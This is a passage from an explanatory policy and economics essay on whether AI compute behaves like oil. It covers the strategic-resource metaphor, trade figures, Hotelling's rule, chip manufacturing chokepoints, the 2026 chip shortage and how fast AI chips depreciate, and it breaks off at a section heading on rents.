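# How AI compute differs from oil, and what the differences mean for policy

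## What people mean when they call compute the new oil

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence. It comes from AI chips, processors designed for AI calculations (also called accelerators or GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Officials, bankers and analysts often call compute the new oil, and the comparison tends to influence policy. A government that thinks of chips like oil will consider reserves, embargoes and rules set in fixed quantities. Whether such policies work depends on how much compute behaves like oil.

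### Chips, operations, stocks and flows

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. An H100, the Nvidia chip that became the usual yardstick for AI hardware after its release in 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 FLOPs per second. Developers use these operations for training, the process of adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers until it does well on its examples, and for inference, running the finished model to answer questions or do work. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

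Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s together supply 10^19 FLOP per second, so at full speed the training takes 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run well below full speed, so a month would be more typical.

The ten thousand chips in that sum are a stock, an amount held at one moment, like the barrels in a tank. The 10^19 operations per second are a flow, an amount per unit of time, like barrels per day. Oil is the same substance in the tank and in the pipeline, but "compute" can refer to either the chips or the operations they perform. A ministry that counts the chips in its country is measuring a stock, while a company that rents an H100 by the hour is buying a flow. Comparing AI supply with energy supply in *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht points out that a state can fill a petroleum reserve but nobody can stockpile AI tokens, the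 fragments of text that a model produces during inference.

### Who makes the comparison, and for what

The US State Department has given the comparison its most official form. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that want to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) quotes the department's introduction, which says that the 20th century "ran on oil and steel" and the 21st "runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". The declaration itself, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces in full, never mentions oil. Its signatories pledge to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to coordinate the protection of sensitive technologies. But Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge, does base policy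 on the comparison. At a briefing that the news site Decode39 covered, he repeated the line about oil and steel and added, "so we're aligning our supply chains accordingly". The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes a fuller argument. It identifies four properties that compute shares with oil, and uses them to argue against the views that compute is no more important than other inputs such as talent or data, and that it is an abundant commodity no government can control.

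Compute is useful to both economies and armies. By the essay's account, OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and models' scores on reasoning tests have risen with training compute across several orders of magnitude. Compute is also concentrated. The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The supply chain is even more concentrated. Nvidia has 80–95% of the AI chip market, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC needs to print them. On control, IAPS cites the Second World War, when Germany ran short of oil and the American embargo of 1941 restricted Japan's supply, and notes that production of the best AI chips is more concentrated today than oil production is. As for scarcity,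 a flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, after inflation.

These properties depend on each other, since a government can withhold a resource only if few others sell it, and withholding it hurts only if the buyer already has too little. IAPS also compares compute to steel production capacity, which differs from a barrel of oil because a mill keeps producing steel year after year.

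Academic work more often uses nuclear technology than oil as the comparison. In *Digital oil*, published in *International Affairs*, Russell and McGravey (2025) argue that oil is the better guide. States built the first nuclear weapons in secret programmes for their own use, whereas private companies develop chips and AI and sell them widely, much as oil companies sell fuel. Russell and McGravey also cite geopolitical rivalry, fragile supply chains and the need for regulation as parallels. On this basis, they recommend domestic policies to keep the market stable, international bodies to oversee the trade in raw materials for chips, norms for the ethical use of AI, and action on the environmental damage of chipmaking.

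Some people still compare compute to nuclear technology. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says the power to allocate hundreds of thousands of top chips is more like basing rights or nuclear cooperation agreements than ordinary export licensing. Its example is the American debate over letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more Nvidia chips a year. In that debate, officials focused on where the chips would be located, who would operate them and what obligations would come with access.

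In early 2026, as war with Iran loomed, Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin compared compute with oil in *If Compute is the New Oil*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. They note that both resources require huge investment up front, attract export controls, and serve civilian economies and armed forces. They expect the Gulf states and the United States to come to depend on each other, with the Gulf supplying cheap energy and capital and the United States supplying chips. Data centres would then be vulnerable to attack in the way oil plants are. In 2019, drone strikes on two Saudi Aramco facilities disrupted nearly half of Saudi production. But Yacoubian and Zabin also note that compute has no single place where one power could capture it. It has several chokepoints (chips, software, energy, data centres), which allow weaker and more conditional pressure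 than the old oil embargoes did.

Financial firms mean something narrower, that compute can be traded like crude. When the derivatives exchange CME Group (2026) announced plans for compute futures, it quoted its chief executive, Terry Duffy, calling compute "the new oil of the 21st century". Futures let a business fix today the price it will pay later, as airlines do with fuel. Under the terms that CME Group (2026) published in August, each contract represents a month's rental of one type of Nvidia chip, so traders would buy and sell the flow of compute. The launch was due in October, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the exchange would not have regulatory approval by then. In China, a Shanghai policy document of June 2026 calls for preparatory research on compute futures, as 张 (2026) notes in *全球首个算力期货即将登场，AI行业定价权或面临洗牌*.

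Some companies that use the metaphor would gain if governments believed it. *Advancing the American AI Stack* (2025), a policy paper from the AI chip maker Groq, traces power from steel to oil to data to compute. Ornn runs a compute price index, and its paper *On Sovereign Compute* says governments everywhere are concluding that compute is a "strategic reserve", like oil in the 1970s. The companies' commercial interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

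People who share the metaphor can want opposite policies. IAPS cites American export controls as evidence that governments can control compute. The economists Campanella and Haigh (2025) call chips and the data they support "the oil of the future," but argue that coercive measures against China have not worked and may have sped up Chinese innovation, so the United States should rely on alliances and domestic production.

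### The trade figures and the "chip-dollar"

In November 2026, Deutsche Bank analysts using International Trade Centre data found that world semiconductor exports had overtaken oil and gas exports for the first time, in the first quarter of that year. *Is Chips the New Oil?* (Ke, 2026) reports four-quarter totals of about $1.61 trillion for semiconductors and $1.53 trillion for oil and gas. By the second quarter, the totals were about $1.60 trillion and $1.47 trillion, according to *美元升值背后* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

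Jim Reid, who heads the bank's macro and thematic research, suggested that after decades of talking about the petrodollar, people should start thinking about the "chip-dollar". *Forget petrodollars, 'chip-dollars' show U.S. power now flows from tech dominance* (Ma, 2026) describes a note in which Reid's colleague Mallika Sachdeva developed the idea. Under a 1974 deal, Saudi Arabia priced its oil in dollars and put its surpluses into American assets, mostly government debt, and the United States provided military security in return. Today Asia's chip exporters put their surpluses into American shares. That money helps American companies build AI data centres, which need more chips. Sachdeva considers this arrangement "inherently riskier" than the old one. American shares are three times as volatile as Treasury debt, and the loop can reverse, with technology earnings and chip orders falling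 together if demand for AI disappoints.

The finding is sound as a measurement of trade, but it is poor evidence that chips behave like oil. Export value is price times quantity, so it does not show what happens when deliveries stop, or whether buyers have substitutes or stockpiles. The total also covers every kind of semiconductor, including phone memory and cheap car controllers, so AI chips make up only part of it.

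The second-quarter figures show the problem. Oil's export total fell at a time when its strategic importance was clear. The gap between chip exports and oil and gas exports widened even though chip exports fell by about $10 billion, because oil and gas exports fell by about $60 billion. The war with Iran had cut crude shipments through the Strait of Hormuz from 21.6 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2025 to 4.9 million in the second quarter of 2026.

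Ke focuses instead on the roles oil played. Almost everything depended on it, and nothing could replace it quickly. Governments withheld and released it to get what they wanted. One government's decision could move the world price within hours, and a jump in that price raised inflation and slowed growth in every importing country at once.

### Six claims inside the comparison

The phrase "compute is the new oil" combines several claims about how a resource behaves. Evidence can support or refute each claim separately, and a policy depends on each one.

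1. Compute is scarce. Buyers want more than makers can supply, and supply cannot catch up quickly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that the tightest limit on AI companies seeking more compute is shifting this year from electricity for data centres to the production of chips, and new chip plants take years to build. Programmes that secure access for favoured users rest on this claim. One is CalCompute, a Californian proposal that Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, describe as a "public AI compute reserve".

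2. Supply is concentrated. If a few firms in a few countries make the product, one government or a small group of them can refuse to sell it. Embargoes need this to be true, whether of oil to Japan in 1941 or of advanced AI chips to China today.

3. Compute can be stored. A holder can buy now and use later, and loses little by waiting. Countries keep oil reserves because crude in a tank or cavern stays useful for years. A national stockpile of chips would need chips to keep in the same way.

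4. Compute runs out when supply is cut. Oil burns, so a country under embargo faces a deadline. If it has S barrels in store, uses c barrels a day and still obtains m barrels a day, it can hold out for S / (c − m) days. With 90 million barrels in store, consumption of 1 million a day and 400,000 a day still coming in, that makes 150 days. Anyone who expects export controls on chips to bite as an oil embargo does is assuming a similar countdown for compute.

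5. Each unit yields a fixed benefit. A barrel of a given grade releases the same heat in any year, whoever burns it. The matching claim for compute is that a given number of FLOP buys a given level of AI capability. Compute thresholds, rules that impose legal duties once a model's training compute passes a set figure, rely on it: the figure marks a steady level of risk only while the exchange rate between FLOP and capability holds still. Futures traders need a milder version, a standard unit to trade. 鲍, in *像对冲原油一样对冲算力？*, reports that the H100 alone comes in more than 50 configurations, and that Silicon Data, the company behind CME's price indexes, converts every rental price to one base configuration before it calculates anything.

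6. Whoever holds more compute is stronger. IAPS ends with a researcher's remark that "owning more will always be good", and Groq predicts that whoever controls AI compute "will shape the century ahead". Export controls take their purpose from this claim, because denying a rival chips is worth the cost only if the rival's AI then falls behind. Governments that pay for national data centres make the same bet on their own behalf. So do the authors of compute thresholds, who use the size of a training run to pick out the models that most need watching.

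## Chips are manufactured, and using them does not use them up

Burning oil destroys it, but a chip that trains one model today can train another tomorrow. A country that can no longer import chips therefore keeps the ones it has, whereas a country that can no longer import oil starts to run down its reserves. Leaving a chip idle does waste computing time that its owner can't recover, while oil stored for a year can still be used.

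Data centres do consume electricity. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so ten thousand of the chips need about 13 megawatts, excluding cooling. If the power fails, the computing stops at once. A country that generates its electricity from imported gas could therefore lose computing in a fuel embargo, but its chips would remain intact.

### Counting the operations

The output of a group of chips follows from four numbers:

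operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip. The share of peak achieved, or utilisation, is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take 10,000 chips of the H100 class at 10^15 FLOP per second each, with 40% utilisation, for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds):

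10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

On day 101 the owner still has the 10,000 chips, minus a few that have failed. Over a full year they deliver about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The oil importer, with 90 million barrels in store and a daily shortfall of 600,000, runs out after 150 days. If a total ban on chip imports began on the same date, the 10,000 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations on day 151, almost the same number as on day 1. The hold-out formula S / (c − m) still works for chips, but c becomes the number of chips that break down each day, and the stock lasts for years. The owner also faces a different kind of loss, because the whole fleet will be slow compared with newer models long before the last chip fails.

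By the same formula, the data centre loses about 10^25 operations if it has no power for 30 of the 100 days. Running the chips later doesn't recover those operations, because the chips could have run then anyway. An embargo can't stop an owner from getting more operations out of existing chips. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50%, for example, adds as many operations as buying 2,500 more chips.

Idle time is expensive enough to dominate investment decisions. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) built a financial model of data centres for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their paper, *The Compute Coalition*, estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is over 5% of its total value and more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. Part of that loss would come from delaying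 any investment, because money that arrives later is worth less, but the owner of an oilfield that opens a year late still has all the oil.

### Hotelling's rule, and why chip owners have no use for it

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out when the owner of an exhaustible resource should sell it. An oil owner can sell a barrel now and earn interest on the money, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (2014) illustrates the choice with oil at $100 a barrel and an interest rate of 5%. An owner who expects a price of $110 next year should wait, because $100 in the bank would grow to only $105, while one who expects $100 should sell today. If all owners expect $110, they hold oil back, which reduces supply and raises today's price to about $105, where selling and waiting are equally profitable.

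Getting oil out of the ground costs money, so what the owner really compares is the price net of extraction cost. With p for the price, c for a constant cost per barrel and r for the interest rate, Hotelling's rule becomes:

p(next year) − c = (1 + r) × (p(now) − c)

Suppose oil sells for $100, costs $40 to extract, and interest is 5%. The net price has to rise from $60 to $63, so the market price rises to $103, an increase of 3%. *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule* (2009), a review article, states the general result that with a constant extraction cost, the market price should still rise, but at a rate below the interest rate.

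Hotelling's rule has forecast prices poorly. The Minneapolis Fed compared the long-run prices of 11 commodities, including oil, with the return on US Treasury securities, which averaged 1.14% a year after inflation in the 20th century. None of the 11 prices rose that fast. Tin came closest, at 0.71% a year. Allowing for extraction costs made the rule look worse, because to fit the prices, those costs would have had to fall so fast that they soon turned negative. The claim that chips differ from oil because oil prices follow Hotelling's rule is therefore weak.

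Hotelling started from an oil owner's choice between selling a barrel this year and keeping it for next year. A chip owner doesn't have that choice, because operations not run today can't be saved, and tomorrow's operations will be available whether or not the chip runs today. Suppose an hour on a chip rents for $2 and uses 15 cents of electricity. The owner should rent it out even if certain that the price will be $4 next month, because turning down $2 today adds no hours to sell next month. Some products of computing can be kept, such as trained models, but a developer can't save a month of unspecified operations and decide later what to do with them.

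Waiting also affects cost differently for chips than for oil. Flagship chips cost far more than they used to, but IAPS notes that hardware has still become steadily more cost-effective because each new chip does so much more work. Buyers who wait therefore usually get more operations per dollar. An owner who leaves chips idle will later have to compete with newer ones that are cheaper per operation. Rental prices for old chips may rise for a while during a shortage, but owners earn the higher price only by running them.

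Hotelling did have a theory that suits chips. In 1925, six years before his article on resources, he published one on depreciation, the loss of value of machines. In that theory, a machine is worth the value of its remaining output, minus its running costs, plus its scrap value, with later sums discounted for interest. Missemer (2022), drawing on new archival material, found that Hotelling saw the two subjects as closely connected. Both concern what an asset's future earnings are worth today. A machine, though, loses value over time even if its owner doesn't use it.

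### Factories and skills instead of geology

Oil is found where geological history left it. A government with no oil in its territory can buy some, find a substitute or go to war for it, but it can't create an oilfield. Chips are made by a chain of companies that have the necessary knowledge, machinery and practice.

Nvidia designs a chip and TSMC manufactures it on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many chips. Printing the finest patterns on the wafer requires ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Other steps, such as laying down thin films and etching them away, require equipment from firms like Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States. TSMC or a specialist firm then does the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate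 the market for this memory. A data centre cannot use the chip until all these steps are complete.

No country pumps even a quarter of the world's crude oil, whereas TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge chips and depends on ASML's machines to do so. Both companies are chokepoints, meaning that so few suppliers can do their work that one government could in principle block it.

It is harder to tell which government has control, though. When a state has oil under its soil, it usually owns the oil or at least decides who may extract it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides AI's supply chain into 137 elements and records, for each country, which elements its companies supply and which are produced or operated on its territory. The two lists often differ. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one is produced or operated in Switzerland. Vietnam's companies supply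 one, and its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to establish that a government has control.

Manufacturing skill can also move. In *The Endless Chip War*, an interview with the site War on the Rocks, the chip researcher Kumar (2026) recalls that Japan's chip industry was a serious competitor to America's until American trade and diplomatic pressure in the mid-1980s set off its decline. Similar pressure could not have moved Saudi Arabia's oilfields, so a chokepoint in chips is less permanent than an oil deposit. Using the chokepoint also gives the targeted country a reason to build its own version of the restricted technology, as China is now trying to do.

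But copying the leaders is slow. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, spoke about competition from Samsung and Intel. CNA's *迎戰三星英特爾 魏哲家：不是去7-11買牛奶、沒捷徑可走* (2026) reports his argument that a customer needs about five years to understand a technology, use it and work with the manufacturer to raise output. Wei has an interest in making rivals sound far behind, but TSMC's own building record points to a similar number of years.

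### Opening a well and building a factory

When oil runs short, some producers can pump more from wells they already have. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2025) defines a country's effective capacity as the production rate it could reach within 90 days and then sustain without damaging its fields. Surplus capacity is the part the country holds back under an agreement among exporters. An older, stricter EIA definition counted only production that could start within 30 days and last at least 90.

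Spare oil production capacity can be small, and only a handful of members of OPEC, the exporters' organisation, have any. In May 2026 the EIA put OPEC's spare capacity for the year at 0.5 million barrels a day, according to Report.az's *OPEC spare capacity to average 2.5M bpd in 2027, EIA says* (2026). Shipments through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen by almost 17 million barrels a day. The forecast for 2027 was 2.5 million, down from 3.8 million, but much of that cut came from no longer counting the United Arab Emirates' spare capacity after it left OPEC.

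Makers of advanced chips have even less spare capacity, because their best production lines are already full. To increase output, they have to build more factories. TSMC's second factory in Phoenix, Arizona, shows roughly how long this takes. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) announced that construction had begun and that production would start in 2026. It later delayed the start to 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that the company then moved the start up to the second half of 2027 after American customers pressed it to hurry.

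Workers finished the building in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), but TSMC then had to install the equipment and get the line to produce usable chips consistently. Each customer also has to test its own designs there before it can rely on them. In October 2026 the company was still installing equipment and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, as the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*. That is nearly five years after construction began, even though TSMC is the most experienced chip manufacturer in the world and its customers were asking it to go faster.

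Arizona is a relatively slow place to build a chip factory. On the same October results call, TSMC said it would add another factory for the same generation of chips in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and aimed to start volume production there in the first half of 2028. An experienced local workforce and nearby suppliers probably account for much of the difference. Even so, a factory that opens in 2028 does not help a buyer who loses access to chips this winter.

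New oilfields can take just as long as new chip factories, but producers and governments also have faster ways to increase the oil supply. A Gulf producer can open valves within weeks, and an American shale company can drill and connect a well in months. Meanwhile, governments can release barrels from storage. Chipmakers have idle production lines during a slump, but in 2026 they were far from a slump.

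### Is steel a better comparison?

IAPS also compares compute to steel-making capacity, which is in several ways a better match than oil. A steel mill, like a data centre full of chips, loses a day's output for every day it stands idle. Mills are expensive, take years to build and need a skilled workforce, and in the 20th century having many of them made a country stronger in both peace and war. An embargo on new mills would have slowed a steel-making country's growth without shutting down its existing mills, and an embargo on new chips would have the same effect on a country that already has data centres.

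A data centre differs from a steel mill in that its output can't be stored. A government can stockpile steel for a war it expects in five years, but it can't stockpile FLOP. In this respect a data centre is more like a power station, which also has to produce at the moment of use. A mill needs ore and coal every day, so a blockade of raw materials can close it, while a data centre needs electricity, cooling and the occasional spare part. A steel mill can also stay useful for decades, much longer than an AI chip.

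Chip factories fit the steel comparison better than data centres do because, like steel mills, they make a physical product that their owners can store and ship. The chips then go into data centres and become productive capacity. Compute has two layers of capacity where steel has one, so the effect of a government's restriction depends on which layer it targets. Blocking a shipment of chips limits how many operations the buyer can perform next year, while blocking a shipment of ASML's chipmaking machines limits how many chips the buyer can make several years from now. Neither affects the operations that the buyer's existing chips are performing today.

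### The case that chips are scarce anyway

People who defend the oil comparison can accept that chips are manufactured goods that last, and still argue that buyers cannot get enough of them. CEPA describes production as "bottlenecked at every stage", from factories, packaging and high-bandwidth memory to electricity and grid connections.

The evidence from 2026 strongly supports them. In June, Wei said that customer demand had "outstripped what we can supply" and called the year's growth "insane" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A month later, the trade newspaper Digitimes reported that Nvidia and other AI chip designers were still short of supply and that orders were spilling over to other manufacturers and packaging firms (Chen 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*). By September, TSMC was short of capacity in its two most advanced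 chip generations and in packaging, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest share (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

On 4 December, at the ground-breaking for a fifth factory in Arizona, Wei told customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." According to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026), he then pointed out the heads of ASML and Lam Research and an Applied Materials executive in the audience, and told customers to remember their faces because their companies had not delivered enough machines. The audience laughed, but the complaint was serious. ASML had warned in October that it could not meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and it had ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, according to HardverFokusz's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026).

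More wafers would not fix every supply shortage. Broadcom, which designs AI chips for other companies, is also short of optical components and printed circuit boards, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). A shortage of either can delay finished hardware even when the chips are ready.

Investment can end a chip shortage by adding factories, but it cannot replenish the oil in the ground. Kumar lists chip shortages in 1994–95, 1998, 2000, 2011 and 2020–23, all of which ended. Some followed a shock such as the tsunami in Japan or the pandemic, but shortages also recur because demand for chips rises and falls, factories are expensive, and manufacturers who fear being left with empty ones expand cautiously. This time TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and is spending $60–64 billion in 2026, a record for the company.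 If ASML is right, relief will not arrive before 2029, and it may take longer if demand for AI keeps growing as it has.

Rapid growth is also the defenders' best answer to the point that chips are not used up. CEPA estimates that demand for AI computing has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In a market growing that fast, a country can keep all its chips and still fall behind. Suppose a country holds 8% of the world's AI chips when its imports stop, and the world total doubles every year. If none of its chips fail and it makes none of its own, its share will fall to 4% after one year and 1% after three.

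## How fast AI chips lose their value

An import ban leaves a country's existing chips in place, but they lose value as they age. Economists call this economic depreciation, meaning a fall in what an asset can earn or sell for, regardless of the value recorded in its owner's accounts. Chips lose value when they break, when newer chips do the same work for less money, and when their owner has a better use for their electricity. How much value they lose depends heavily on demand. The H100, for example, became more expensive to rent in 2026, four years after its release.

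### Physical failure

Heat and electrical stress gradually damage chips. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an analysis for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites an unnamed Google architect who thought GPUs running at 60–70% utilisation, which is standard for AI, last one or two years, and three at most.

That is one person's estimate, and the evidence from large clusters doesn't fit it well. Meta published records from training Llama 3, its 2024 model, on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these interruptions, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Even if each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the loss would be about 9% a year, and at that rate three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years. The true loss was probably smaller, because technicians can reset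 or repair many faulty GPUs. However, failures may become more common as chips age, and 54 days is too short a period to tell.

*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites the research firm Alpine Macro as noting that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own use, at full utilisation. This doesn't count TPUs that failed earlier, but it rules out three years as a general limit on how long AI chips stay useful.

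Failures affect what an old chip is good for. Llama 3's training stopped about once every three hours because thousands of chips were working on one job, and a single fault could halt them all. When a server running inference fails, usually only that server's work stops. Owners therefore have a reason to move ageing chips from training to inference.

### Newer chips that do more per dollar

A working chip loses value when a better one comes out. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours on an H100 and 400 hours on a newer chip that rents for $5 an hour. The job costs $2,000 on the new chip, so the H100's owner can't charge more than $2 an hour for it. If the new chip's rent falls to $4, the most the H100 can earn falls to $1.60, although it works as well as before. In general:

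highest rent for the old chip = rent of the new chip ÷ how many times faster the new chip is

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate, the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by about 23% a year. Gains on particular kinds of work can be larger. According to Kshirsagar, Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip one generation newer than the H100, does inference four to five times as fast. The GB200 also costs more, so the gain per dollar is smaller.

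The size of the gain depends on the job. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by a chip research firm, finds that the largest inference models often run best on Nvidia's newest systems, while H100s are still the best value for some training jobs. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) reports that the cloud company Massed Compute listed the A100, the H100's 2020 predecessor, at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour in October 2026 and the H100 at $2.73. The A100 can be worth renting at half the H100's rate even though it has only about a third of the peak speed. Its larger version has as much memory as a standard H100, and many inference jobs depend more on memory than on arithmetic.

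### What a chip is worth

With the scrap value left out, Hotelling's 1925 theory of machines gives the value of a chip as:

value = sum over future years of (rent − power cost) × hours ÷ (1 + r)^years from now

Rent and power cost are in dollars per hour, and r is the interest rate. In this example, a chip rents for $2.40 an hour in its first year, uses 15 cents of electricity an hour and has customers for 8,000 hours a year. Its rent falls by 30% each year, while its power cost stays the same. The interest rate is 10%, and the owner collects each year's earnings at the end of that year.

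| Year | Rent per hour | Earned that year after power | Value at start of year | Book value, six-year schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.40 | $18,000 | $40,300 | $40,300 |
| 2 | $1.68 | $12,240 | $26,300 | $33,600 |
| 3 | $1.18 | $8,210 | $16,700 | $26,900 |
| 4 | $0.82 | $5,390 | $10,200 | $20,200 |
| 5 | $0.58 | $3,410 | $5,800 | $13,400 |
| 6 | $0.40 | $2,030 | $3,000 | $6,700 |
| 7 | $0.28 | $1,060 | $1,300 | $0 |
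| 8 | $0.20 | $380 | $350 | $0 |
| 9 | $0.14 | −$90 | $0 | $0 |

For eight years, the chip earns more in rent than its electricity costs. In the ninth year it no longer does, and the owner should switch it off. But the chip has already lost three-quarters of its value by the start of the fourth year, when it still has five years of profitable use left.

The last column assumes that the owner paid $40,300 for the chip and its share of the server, and spreads that cost evenly over six years. At the start of the fourth year, the chip's book value is twice what the chip is worth.

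These results depend mostly on how fast the rent falls. If it falls 50% a year instead of 30%, the chip is worth only $26,800 when new, and the rent barely covers the electricity in the fifth year. The model leaves out the costs of staff, repairs and floor space. Including them would make it sensible to switch the chip off sooner.

### When electricity is scarce

Electricity costs 15 cents an hour, so it hardly affects the chip's value until the chip's last years. Electricity matters far more when a data centre has no spare power. CEPA notes that queues for grid connections last years, so an owner who wants to install new chips may have to unplug old ones first.

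The temptation to do so grows quickly. Epoch AI found in 2024 that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can supply about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The same power would run about 40,000 H100s, at 1.25 kilowatts for each chip's share of a ten-kilowatt server. If a GB300 does as much inference as four H100s, which is the low end of Kshirsagar's figure for the slightly older GB200, the site can do 2.4 times as much inference with GB300s.

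An owner with a fixed supply of power should compare what each chip earns per kilowatt-hour. Suppose a new chip rents for $6 an hour, costs $3.90 an hour in electricity and purchase price, and draws 2.1 kilowatts. It earns $2.10 an hour after costs, or $1 per kilowatt-hour. To match that, an H100 that draws 1.25 kilowatts has to earn $1.25 an hour after electricity costs, which requires a rent of $1.40. The chip in the table rents for more than that in its second year and less in its third. It is therefore worth running for eight years at a site with spare power, but for only two at a site without.

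A displaced chip still works, and its owner can sell it or move it to a site that has power. Displacement also requires new chips, and when makers can't deliver enough, as in most of 2026, owners have little reason to unplug old ones. But 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial report from December, warns that future chip deliveries may exceed what data centres can install.

### The dispute over accounting lives

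When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the chip. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if the company expects to use it for four years, but $5,000 a year if it expects to use it for eight. The longer estimate raises reported profits without any change in the chip itself.

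The companies with the largest cloud and AI data centres used to write off their servers over three or four years. Most now take five or six. In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called lengthening write-off periods like this a common fraud of the modern era. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, he thinks the hardware's economic life is two to three years.

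His figure comes to about $59 billion a year, which is large even for these companies. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together now record about $116 billion a year in depreciation, nearly double the amount two years earlier, according to *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* (李佳, 2026).

Kshirsagar made a similar case in autumn 2025. He estimated that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, because they wear out and become obsolete, and argued that longer depreciation schedules distort competition. His example is Microsoft, which was spending about $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure. If half of that buys hardware that lasts three years, replacing it costs about $13 billion a year, but Microsoft reports about half that on a six-year schedule. Kshirsagar argues that the low reported costs let the hyperscalers and the AI developers they back sell cheaply while customers are choosing suppliers.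 By the time the full cost appears in the accounts, customers may find it too expensive to switch.

Kshirsagar also considered what would happen if the boom ended badly. After the telecoms bust of 2001, other companies bought fibre-optic cable at very low prices and used it for decades. Three-year-old chips would be much less useful to a newcomer whose rivals had current ones. He presented all this as work in progress and invited corrections.

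Nvidia replied to the critics that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long they have seen them last. Alpine Macro's analysts also thought the fears were overstated. They said that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally, and that a growing share of AI work is inference, where a larger number of old chips can often replace a few new ones. They also expected demand for older chips from China, through the black market if necessary. The trade site SiliconANGLE claims that moving chips to less demanding work, which it calls "cascading", makes them last two to three times as long.

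Accountants also have reasons to doubt the accusation of fraud. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, points out that under accounting rules an asset's useful life is the time a particular company expects to use it, so companies with different plans can reasonably choose different lives. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also subtract the expected resale price before spreading the cost over those years. A company that picks too long a life eventually has to report the loss. In early 2025, Amazon cut the life of some equipment from six years to five, citing faster progress in AI, and took charges of about $920 million on equipment it was retiring early. In the same reporting season, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years.

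Much of this dispute comes from confusing how long a chip works with how fast it loses value. The chip in the table stays worth running for eight years, which fits Alpine Macro's evidence that old processors are still busy. But by its fourth year it has lost far more value than a six-year schedule shows, which fits the critics' view. Rajgopal notes that old chips still working proves neither that the accounting is right nor that the investment earns enough. Used-chip prices would be better evidence of value, but few used AI chips change hands, and shortages and gluts distort what buyers pay. Rents are the next best evidence, and in late 2025 they began to shift in a direction that weakened the critics' case.

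### What happened to rents

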